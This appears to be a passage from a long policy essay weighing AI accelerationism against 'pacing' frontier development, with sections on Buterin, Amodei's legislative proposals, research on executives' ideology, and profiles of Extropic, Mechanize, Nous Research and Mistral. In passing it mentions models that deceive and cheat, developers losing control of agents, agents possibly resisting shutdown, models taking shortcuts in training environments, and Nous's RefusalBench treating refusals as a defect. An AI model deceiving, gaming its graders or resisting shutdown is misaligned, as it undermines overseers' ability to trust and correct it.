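Vitalik Buterin fears both the technology and the people who might control it. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he opposed keeping the world roughly as it is, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies reduce the harm that others do, and he doesn't expect profit-maximising companies to choose these on their own. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential progress, which means developing some technologies ahead of others.

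Most of his examples protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. Better ventilation can remove airborne viruses and far-ultraviolet lamps can kill them, whether they come from a bat or a laboratory. Formal verification lets programmers prove mathematically that software does what they intended. Someone can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they are over 18 without revealing who they are. Community Notes, a feature of Twitter, adds a correction to a post only when users who normally disagree find it helpful. By November 2024, when *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a day of talks on the subject, the programme also included longevity research and physical resilience.

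Verdon could support nearly all of this. D/acc is also useful to people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because cleaner air would prevent ordinary flu as well as engineered plagues. Its weakness is that defences take years to build and may not work against an AI far more capable than the people defending themselves. Buterin recognised this, and in January 2025 he proposed a "soft pause", an emergency ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The bodies could only stop all the chips or none, so they couldn't use the system against one country or company.

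Buterin and Verdon debated in 2026 on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. According to the episode notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, they discussed thermodynamics, open hardware and artificial life, and spent about eight of more than 90 minutes on whether to slow AI down.

Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin does not oppose AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He argued that more computing power can't speed up changes that have to take account of people's individual circumstances. He pointed out that some Americans were building advanced technology while others in the same city were homeless. On the most generous estimate of what AI could do for health, a four-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction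 by about three percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Buterin's view is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is large and the extra time would be useful, but much harder to defend for someone who puts the whole risk at 1%.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed why trust in authority drives so much of the disagreement about AI. His argument with Verdon is a good example. Both want open technology and fear concentrated power, but Buterin will consider an emergency brake if its designers divide control of it carefully enough, while Verdon expects the wrong people to get hold of any such brake eventually.

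### Pacing on accelerationist grounds

Someone who wants AI as soon as possible might still have reason to slow it down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) puts the idea in a subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The phrase adapts a saying from military training, which means that soldiers who rush make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

Nuclear power shows how this can happen to a whole industry. The 33-year halt in American reactor approvals followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which killed nobody directly. The accident was only one reason for the halt, since costs had already begun to rise. Still, an engineer in 1978 who wanted as many reactors as possible should have accepted a delay that would have prevented the accident. IFP sees a similar danger for AI, where disruption could provoke badly designed measures such as broad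 bans on new data centres.

If an AI disaster would lead governments to freeze development for 30 years, a one-year slowdown brings the technology sooner on average as long as it lowers the chance of that freeze by more than about 3.3 percentage points (one in 30). This argument doesn't require a belief in human extinction. But an accelerationist who thinks a freeze would last only two years would need the slowdown to lower the chance of one by more than 50 points, and would probably prefer to keep going.

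Slowing the development of frontier models doesn't have to slow the use of AI either. At the San Francisco conference, 정 reports, Amodei said that today's AI delivers only 5 to 10% of its potential value, so companies could keep developing and spreading it while they slowed work on frontier models. If he is right, many of the benefits Andreessen wants depend on hospitals and businesses adopting models that already exist.

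### Amodei's measures

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

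His September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators with access much like an employee's would check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because agreements between competitors to hold back may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators.

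By November, Amodei wanted legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and set out five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied to the principles the next day.

| Principle | What Amodei proposes | Response from Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally | Supports it |
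| Testing and auditing | Governments or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block training, internal use or release | Supports it, but expects disputed decisions |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company check its safety practices | Supports it |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Promising, but too short |
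| Capability thresholds | Models that reach certain abilities go no further without matching gains in safety and security | Prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research |

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit as an experiment. Safety researchers may still use the new model during that time. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model.

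A waiting period has more effect the faster AI progresses. Suppose developers need each model's help to build the next. If building a model takes a year, a 75-day wait makes each cycle about 20% longer, but if building takes 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long. Older models would keep helping during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.

In a model by Lifland and his colleagues, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement.

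Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, considers these delays far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a stronger domestic measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would have auditors verify how companies use their computing power, and then limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, and call even this "most likely insufficient".

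People who agree to pacing can mean very different things by it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would involve in practice, so opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive.

### Replies to the case for pacing

Critics say pacing would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be sincere but thinks extra time would also serve the leading laboratories' strategic interests.

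Whether they are right depends on the measure. If every developer had to pay for evaluators and audits, the largest could afford them most easily, which is a good reason to exempt small firms, as Amodei proposes. A limit on the speed of development restricts the leader most and gives its rivals time to catch up. Standards that the leading companies write together are more worrying, because the companies could choose tests that their own models already pass.

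Karpf favours slowing AI down but doesn't trust companies to do it themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he compares Anthropic's invited evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have influence because the government can punish banks. Amodei's November plan partly answers this criticism by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block models.

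Foreign competition limits how long a country can slow down alone. Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate, in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A two-month delay fits easily within that lead, but the year that Larsen and Dean propose could use up all of it. Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips to preserve the lead. These might extend it, but they can't add the many years Lifland thinks necessary, so Lifland's plan depends on a deal with China, unlike Amodei's early steps.

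The advocates of pacing also keep building. Amodei defends this with his idea of a "Race to the Top", in which a successful, careful company makes its rivals more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who wants more caution, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait even though its chief executive recommends at least 60 days, which shows how much commercial pressure remains. But we would also expect this if the argument about competition is right, and someone who believes that argument can consistently ask for a rule while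 declining to stop alone.

### The cruxes

The most important disagreement is about how likely an unrecoverable loss is. Someone who thinks AI can only cause disasters that humanity would survive should tolerate far more trial and error, and has little reason to slow down more than is needed to avoid accidents and political backlash. Incidents like the one at OpenAI are evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but weak evidence that the result could be extinction. The evidence would be stronger if agents began to resist being shut down and developers failed to stop them.

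People who agree on the danger may still disagree about whether delay improves safety. Amodei expects a year or two of study to achieve a great deal, Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and an accelerationist may believe that researchers can learn what to fix only by studying more capable models. Waiting periods of several weeks offer a modest test. If researchers regularly find and repair serious faults in new models during that time, longer waits are worth considering. If they find none, either the models are safe or the researchers don't know how to detect the faults.

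The last disagreement is over who would hold the power to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project believes that the American government could already order companies to pace development, while a reader objected that no law allows it. Officials stopped Anthropic's models in June with one letter, so the lack of a suitable law may give companies little protection. Verdon fears that such power would end in permanent tyranny, which, like extinction, could not be undone. He therefore reasons much as his opponents do, accepting a sacrifice now to avoid a small chance of an irreversible loss. If pacing lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two, someone who thought these outcomes equally bad should oppose it. The same person should support a narrower power, with published standards and a right of appeal, if it provided most of the safety with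 much less risk of abuse.

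## Conviction or business interest: how to tell them apart

Accelerationist founders usually stand to profit from the policies they recommend, and the critic Molly White thinks this explains their philosophy. In her newsletter Citation Needed, she called both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. She observed that philosophies from Silicon Valley all seem to make their followers richer, and asked where to find the former billionaires who had adopted one and then decided they could not defend their fortunes. She also thought either creed could justify almost anything a follower already wanted to do, in which case it can hardly be guiding anyone's decisions.

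But a profitable belief can still be sincere. Surgeons earn money from operations and mostly believe in them. White conceded that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, which is the kind of sacrifice she was looking for. E/acc calls for building companies instead, so a sincere accelerationist could get rich with a clear conscience. The missing billionaires are therefore weak evidence against e/acc in particular.

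Mike Masnick makes a similar charge about politics in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said on their podcast that they were backing Donald Trump for his technology policies. Masnick notes that they spent a long time complaining that President Biden would not meet them, and that they were very pleased with a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club. He concludes that they wanted access and power. They did enjoy the access, but people who believe in a policy also want to meet the politicians who decide it. At the dinner they discussed repealing Biden's executive order on AI, and repeal suited both their stated principles and their investments.

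Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats the beliefs as more than a cover for business interests. She argues that faith that superintelligence will arrive soon has spread well beyond the fringes of the industry, and that much of SpaceX's pitch to investors in its June 2026 share offering depended on it. This is better evidence of the idea's spread than of what executives privately think, since a company raising money has good reason to promise superintelligence whether or not its executives believe in it.

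### Reports that e/acc has faded

By 2026 some observers doubted that e/acc still existed as a movement. *what is up with e acc*, a LessWrong post from that year, suggested that it "barely exists" and that journalists keep it alive because they want a colourful opponent for AI safety. One reader replied that e/acc was a brief meme that had died. As evidence, the reader said that London's large e/acc meetups had stopped, although smaller ones continued under other names.

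One explanation is that e/acc failed. Another reader pointed out that its followers had nothing distinctive to do except post on Twitter, which is a poor basis for a lasting movement. AI had also become an everyday product that many people associated with lost jobs, which made it harder to be excited about.

The other explanation is that e/acc won. Several readers thought many people in technology held its views without using its name. In 2023 the label marked its users as rebels against regulators and worried experts. Once a friendly government took office and companies everywhere were racing to build AI, wanting faster progress no longer set anyone apart.

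Former supporters should now be more willing to accept safety constraints if the movement failed, and as resistant as before if it won. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) offers some evidence that the resistance survived. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine surged in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee's resignation thread about AI's dangers went viral and Dario Amodei called for pacing. Many of the accounts belonged to people with ties to the industry or the White House, though some had no known connection to either. Johnston, who is critical of the industry, chose accounts that were already making these attacks, so his counts show when those accounts attacked more often, but not how many people agreed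 with them.

### Three hypotheses

Founders' words and their companies' conduct could be related in at least three ways.

The conviction hypothesis is that founders act on the creed even when doing so harms their interests. The business-interest hypothesis is that customers, investors, competitors and laws determine what a company does, so companies with the same incentives act alike whatever their founders say. The signalling hypothesis is that founders change what they say to suit the fashion, but not what they do. Studio Dirt takes this view of the technology world, suggesting that ideologies there replace one another as quickly as cheap clothes.

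| Situation | Conviction | Business interest | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer demands safety tests that the founder thinks pointless | Some founders refuse and lose the sale | The company runs the tests | The founder may mock the tests in public, but the company runs them |
| Two rivals have similar products and customers but opposite creeds | They act differently | They act alike | They talk differently and act alike |
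| A company takes the lead and would now gain from rules it used to oppose | The founder still opposes them | The company starts to support them | The founder says whatever is popular at the time |
| The creed goes out of fashion | Words and conduct stay the same | Conduct stays the same | Words change and conduct stays the same |

Signalling and business interest can both apply to the same founder, because signalling mainly explains what founders say and business interest mainly explains what they do. A founder could also be sincere about some things and opportunistic about others.

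Most of what accelerationist founders do is consistent with both conviction and business interest. Skipping a month of tests saves money and fits accelerationist beliefs. Opposing a licensing law protects a start-up from legal costs, and its founder may sincerely see the law as a step towards tyranny. Even publishing a model's weights, which gives away an expensive asset, can help a company that is behind, because it attracts developers and lowers what the leading companies can charge.

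A founder's decision to skip outside testing is weak evidence of conviction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 80% of convinced accelerationists would skip it, and so would 70% of founders who care only about profit. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, learning that a founder had skipped the tests should raise the probability of conviction from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose 20% of convinced founders would turn down a valuable contract on principle, but only 2% of the others would. Learning that a founder had done so should raise the probability from 50% to 91%. The informative cases are therefore those in which a founder's professed beliefs conflict with their financial interests, and there are few of them.

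### What management research has found

Researchers who study ordinary companies have faced the same problem for longer and with far more data. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) tested whether liberal chief executives put more effort into corporate social responsibility, or going beyond a company's own interests for the good of society. The researchers measured the ideology of 249 American chief executives by their political donations in the ten years before they took the job, so the demands of the job could not have influenced the donations.

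Companies with liberal chief executives improved their corporate social responsibility (CSR) more than companies with conservative ones, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. The liberals also kept up their efforts when profits were poor, while the conservatives cut back. In their own summary, published by Social Science Space as *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), the researchers call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" of CSR. This comes close to a test of conviction because CSR is harder to afford when profits are poor, but a board that already wanted more CSR might have chosen a liberal chief executive to deliver it.

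Later studies mostly agree. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covered 751 American chief executives and 3,136 company-years, and again linked liberal chief executives to more responsible conduct and less irresponsible conduct. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility* reports that their efforts fell by 18% when a president who shared their politics was in office. If accelerationists behave the same way, a friendly administration could make them quieter without changing what they believe, which would fit the view that e/acc faded because it won.

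Petrenko and colleagues found in 2016 that chief executives' ideology did not predict improvements in CSR. The largest review so far, *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026), supports Chin and colleagues' findings. It combined 420 studies of many traits and found that only liberalism, gender and political connections had opposite relationships with responsible and irresponsible conduct.

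Employees' beliefs matter too. In *Red, blue, and purple firms* (2017), Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick used employees' political donations to measure the politics of Fortune 500 companies. Companies with more liberal workforces made greater improvements in corporate social responsibility, especially if they depended heavily on skilled staff. AI laboratories depend on skilled staff more than almost any other business, so a laboratory's caution may come from its researchers rather than its founder.

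Corporate social responsibility programmes are weak evidence of conviction, because a company can improve its reputation with a few inexpensive ones. Debt and investment are harder to fake. Hutton, Jiang and Kumar, in *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers*, found that companies with Republican managers borrowed less, spent less on research and made less risky investments. They also studied changes of chief executive, including cases where the previous one had died. Those cases are useful because a death doesn't usually result from the company's strategy. Companies borrowed more cautiously when the new managers were more conservative, although the board still chose the successor and may have wanted the change.

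Rice (2024), in *Executive Partisanship and Corporate Investment*, found that companies invest more when their managers share the president's party. The managers' trades in their own companies' shares suggested that they had truly become more optimistic. The extra investment was associated with lower profits and lower returns for shareholders. Political belief had apparently changed what managers expected to be profitable, which makes conviction hard to separate from business interest. An accelerationist who skips safety tests may be seeking profit, but she expects none from the tests because she thinks the danger is imaginary. A founder with the same incentives and more fear might expect the tests to prevent a ruinous lawsuit.

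Executives' beliefs also seem to correlate with conduct that no company would advertise. *CEO Political Partisanship and Corporate Misconduct* (2025) reports more misconduct between 2010 and 2018 at Fortune 500 companies with more partisan chief executives. This correlation doesn't show that partisanship caused the misconduct, but it is hard to dismiss as public relations.

The closest evidence on technology founders comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies, and 691 of them replied, a response rate of 16%. Among the American respondents, 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. On regulation, they were about as conservative as Republican donors.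 Yet 76% supported higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, which many of them would have had to pay, and only about 24% agreed with a description of libertarianism.

If founders followed simple self-interest, they would oppose both the taxes and the regulations. Broockman and colleagues also found many of the founders' views among Stanford computer science students, who had no companies to protect, but not among biology students. They conclude that economic interest matters but can't fully explain the founders' dislike of regulation. This weakens White's veneer thesis, at least as an account of what founders think. The survey didn't measure what the founders' companies did, and some of the students may have been thinking of their future careers.

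The best evidence on signalling concerns the language executives use. *Corporate Culture Messaging and National Politics* (Holland and Im, 2025) analysed conference calls with investors from 2002 to 2021. After American politics became more polarised in 2010, executives talked less about innovation, by about 3% at companies based in Democratic-leaning places and 10% at those in Republican-leaning ones. Holland and Im found no consistent change in results such as patents when executives changed their language along political lines, but companies that talked more about innovation than others at a given time tended to have more patents. A founder's long-held position may therefore reveal more about a company than a sudden change of slogan.

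Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Corporate Speech* (2025) describes a similar fashion. Companies made far more partisan statements in 2022 than in 2012, and most of the increase was in Democratic-leaning language, whatever the chief executive's politics. Share prices tended to do worse than expected after these statements. Following a fashion in speech can evidently cost shareholders money, so a cost alone doesn't prove conviction.

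None of these studies concerns AI safety, and most cover large, established companies whose boards can overrule the chief executive. Many AI founders have firmer control. If power strengthens the effect of belief, as Chin and colleagues found, these founders' beliefs should matter more. Intense competition could cancel out this effect if founders who act on beliefs that hurt their business lose ground to rivals.

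### Four measures of conduct

Four kinds of conduct leave enough public evidence for outsiders to compare AI companies. Each can mislead.

The first measure is whether a company has published a safety framework. Publishing one commits a company to little, because the company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them later. If a law requires a framework, publishing one may show only that the company obeys the law. A small developer whose models are far behind the frontier may reasonably lack one.

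A system card counts as published at launch if it appears by the day customers first get the model. A card published a month later can't help those customers decide whether to start using the model. The contents need careful reading because the developer decides what to include. A card with many alarming results may come from the most careful company, since more thorough testing finds more faults.

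Outside testing before release means people independent of the developer examine the model before customers get it. The testers might have had two months with full access or two days with a restricted version, and the developer might have ignored what they found. Testers may also need the developer's permission to publish their findings. Some companies may let governments test their models in secret, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that no outsider tested them.

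The last measure is whether a company has delayed, limited or cancelled a release for safety. This is the most informative of the four because it usually costs more than publishing a document, but the company's stated reason may not be the real one. A developer that is short of chips might prefer to say that its model is too dangerous to sell widely, a claim that also advertises the model. Sometimes a government has asked for the delay, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The measure is also likely to miss some real restraint, because a company that abandons a dangerous model may never disclose that it existed.

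A good record on these measures doesn't rule out recklessness elsewhere. Ozgen and colleagues found that companies that acted more responsibly in some ways also tended to act somewhat more irresponsibly in others. The measures also can't be used to identify motives directly, since a company might test carefully only because banks won't buy its model otherwise. They are most useful for comparing companies with similar models and customers but founders with opposite views.

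## What companies led by opponents of caution build and release

The founders of Extropic, Mechanize, Nous Research, Mistral and Character.AI have all argued publicly against some form of caution about AI. Extropic designs chips and Mechanize sells training material to larger laboratories, so neither has a model of its own to test or hold back. The other three offer models to the public, so outsiders can compare them on safety frameworks, system cards, outside testing and restraint in release.

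### Extropic

Guillaume Verdon, whose slogan is "accelerate or die", runs Extropic with his co-founder Trevor McCourt. They want to cut the energy AI uses by building computers that exploit random noise instead of suppressing it.

Generative AI relies heavily on sampling. A model works out how likely various outputs are, then picks one at random in line with those odds. Ordinary chips do this with exact arithmetic. Extropic's basic circuit, the pbit, uses the heat noise in a transistor to flicker between two states, and a programmer can set how much of its time it spends in each. On the company's Z1 chip, every pbit connects to sixteen neighbours. If +1 and −1 stand for the two states, the standard formula for such a network is

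P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), where x = h + J₁s₁ + J₂s₂ + … + J₁₆s₁₆.

Here h is the pbit's own bias, each s is a neighbour's state and each J is the strength of the link to that neighbour. Suppose h is zero, three neighbours at +1 have links of strength 0.5, and the other links are zero. Then x is 1.5, and the pbit will be at +1 about 95% of the time. A programmer can adjust the biases and links to make the whole network settle into useful patterns, such as an image of a handwritten digit.

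Extropic (2025) acknowledged that its first chip, X0, was too small to be commercially useful. The company built it into a desktop test machine and had shipped dozens of them by summer 2026, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*, a *Wired* repost, mentions frontier AI laboratories, weather-modelling start-ups and several governments among the first users. Extropic's Z1 chip has 269,568 pbits and uses less than a watt. The company has sent the finished design for manufacture, but customers won't get early access until 2027.

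The Z1 has 215,904 adjustable link settings. Extropic plans a cluster of a billion pbits, which would need about 3,700 chips and have some 800 million settings at the same ratio. A large language model in 2025 could have 405 billion parameters. Link settings and model parameters serve different functions, so the comparison is rough, but the hardware seems far from able to run a frontier model. Extropic promises up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of graphics chips on suitable tasks, but has not shown this on a frontier language model.

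Extropic has therefore affected frontier AI only indirectly, through Verdon's advocacy and some free programming tools. None of the four measures applies to it, and there is no change in safety practice to explain. But if its chips eventually deliver even a small part of the promised savings, they could speed up AI more than the release of any single model, and for all developers, however careful they are.

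On July 29, 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million in research funding. Verdon said the company was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration". Less than seven weeks earlier, the same department had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos, using the kind of central power Verdon warns about. A founder who acted only on that fear might have refused the money. Verdon could answer that a research grant gives officials little control over AI and that cheap chips would spread it more widely. Conviction explains well why he chose such a risky technology, which turns his interest in thermodynamics into a product, but ordinary business interest is enough to explain the deal.

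### Mechanize

Mechanize's founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, wrote the essay that compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. They believe that nobody can stop AI from replacing human workers and that this should happen sooner rather than later. Their company has about 35 staff and sells a product meant to bring this about.

Mechanize's product is the reinforcement learning environment, a sort of practice job for an AI. It might contain a copy of a large program, instructions from an imaginary manager and a grader that checks the result. The model attempts the job many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The difficulty has to be right, because if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, training has no better attempts to reinforce. In an essay on working there, the company tells applicants that they must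 foresee where a model "will take shortcuts that a careful human engineer wouldn't".

In February 2026, Mechanize's job advert *Senior Software Engineer* (2026) described the company's goal as the full automation of the economy and its customers as the leading laboratories. By April, Mechanize was describing itself to applicants more modestly, as a maker of environments that frontier laboratories use to train and evaluate coding models. Recruiters often reword adverts, and the company kept its old motto on another job site, so the change may be routine, though it could also be an attempt to soften the message for a public worried about jobs.

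Mechanize also advertised for a safety specialist, offering $300,000 a year for a "Research Engineer, Alignment" to write tests of whether models flatter users, lie or take unsafe actions. One copy of the advert ran until early July 2026. On another site, Mechanize offered $500,000 for a remote version of the job.

Someone can consistently think automation is inevitable and still want the machines to behave well. Customers also have commercial reasons to pay for such tests. A company that buys an AI programmer doesn't want one that lies about whether its code works, and laboratories need material for the safety tests they report in system cards. Customer demand is therefore the most likely reason for the advert and the new line of work. The advert can't show how many of these tests Mechanize has sold or whether they are any good.

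The company's founding shows more sign of conviction. Besiroglu and Erdil came from Epoch AI, a respected research group, and many people who had admired its research were dismayed when they announced in 2025 that they wanted to automate all work. The founders accepted some damage to their reputations, though they also stood to make a great deal of money.

Mechanize is much closer to the frontier than the other four companies, because laboratories use its environments to train unreleased models. It lists among its backers Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2025. Douglas has invested in Mechanize even though Anthropic campaigns for pacing and Mechanize's founders consider resistance futile.

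### Nous Research

Nous Research objects to a narrower kind of caution, the refusal of users' requests. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which three of the company's co-founders helped to write, criticizes "policy rigidity" in rival models. It says these models issue disclaimers and stress company policy even when a request is plainly fictional. When Nous Research announced Hermes 4, it called the model "unencumbered by censorship" and "neutrally aligned", by which it means that the model should follow its user's values rather than its developer's.

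To measure refusals, Nous built a test called RefusalBench. Its researchers listed 32 categories of request that frontier models usually decline and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. They gave the prompts to each model five times and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. Models earn points for answering, except in three categories where they earn them for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

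| Model | Developer | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning first | Nous Research | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, answering directly | Nous Research | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 4.8 |

If the 32 categories are of equal size, a model that refused every request would still score about 9, so the score is not simply the share of requests a model answers, and GPT-5's result is close to the bottom of the scale. With only 166 prompts, a score near 57 could be off by seven or eight points either way. Hermes 4's lead over Grok 4 might be luck, but its lead over GPT-5 is far too large to be.

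A more serious problem is that the test counts how often a model answers but doesn't measure what harm the answers could do. A model can gain points by playing a villain in a story, which is harmless, or by explaining how to break into a hospital's computers. A weak model might also answer a dangerous question badly and still get full marks.

The founders' views clearly affected the product. Nous set out to reduce refusals when it made Hermes 4 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the score rose from 21.7 to 57.1. Another company, Deep Cogito, did not have that aim. It started from the same Meta model and produced one of about the same size that scored 15.4.

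The extra training also took little computing time. Nous used 192 chips for about fifteen and a half days, or some 72,000 chip-hours. That is about a fifth of 1% of the roughly 31 million chip-hours Meta reported using to train the original, though Meta's chips were slower. Most of the extra training was meant to improve reasoning, so a developer who only wanted to remove refusals could use much less. Because Meta had released the model's weights, Nous could undo much of Meta's choice about when the model should refuse.

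On the four measures, Nous has a mixed record. It released the model with a technical report and every answer the model gave in its evaluations, which is more than most large laboratories do. But the report covers mathematics, coding and creative writing and includes no tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Nous does not appear to have published a safety framework, arranged outside safety testing or delayed a model because of its dangers.

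Nous Research's later releases continue in the same direction. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports the best RefusalBench score of any popular model, from a system small enough to run on a good home computer. Nous trained it twice, once in the usual way and once over the internet, using 24 groups of machines in different data centres coordinated through a blockchain. The second version did slightly better. If developers could train frontier models this way, inspectors would find it much harder to monitor them. So far, Nous has used the method only for the final stage of training a fairly small model that ByteDance had already built. *Hermes Agent* (2026), a program that lets an AI work continuously on a user's own server, heads the company's list of releases, which does not include a Hermes 5.

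Of the three hypotheses, conviction fits Nous best. The company advertises a quality that would worry a bank or a school, gives its weights away and spends scarce engineering time on decentralised training. These choices also make some business sense, because many users are tired of refusals and the cryptocurrency investors who back the company have reason to like a blockchain network. But Nous rewards refusals in three categories, so its founders evidently don't think a model should do whatever its user asks. No customer, court or regulator seems to have made the company change course.

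### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023, thinks the worst dangers of AI are imaginary. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it. In early 2026 he called extreme risks "still science fiction" and American executives' warnings about them a deliberate diversion. He does worry about AI systems that manipulate voters, and points out that the companies issuing the warnings own the systems best able to do it. This concern is reasonable, but it also suits Mistral, which competes with those companies.

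Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a bare download link on Twitter. It did the same in December with a stronger model, Mixtral, and did not publish an explanation until days later. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts both among the key open-weight models of that year. The links used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file share it with others, so Mistral could not have withdrawn the models even on the first day. Mistral wrote little about safety in the documentation, but it did state that the conversational version of Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work on guardrails with its users.

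Business interest explains this at least as well as accelerationism does. Mistral was a few months old and needed attention from developers, and giving away a good model was a quick way to get it. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, reports that Mensch presented openness as the way to beat richer competitors. But when Mistral had a model good enough to charge for, Mistral Large in February 2024, it did not release the weights. The company is not especially open about its methods either. It scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* for disclosing how it acquires its training data.

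European law then gave Mistral a reason to take safety documents more seriously. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, although the European Commission could start enforcing them only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes how the code requires developers of the riskiest models to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and stay below it. They must also write a safety framework and a report on each such model. In return, regulators presume that signatories are obeying the law, and ALLAI, in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), expects them to face fewer audits.

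Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, though companies were free to refuse. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Meta as the most notable company that did. An easier relationship with regulators mattered more to Mistral than to Meta because Mistral's main customers are European businesses and governments. An earlier, purely voluntary promise had achieved less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and Mistral missed the deadline.

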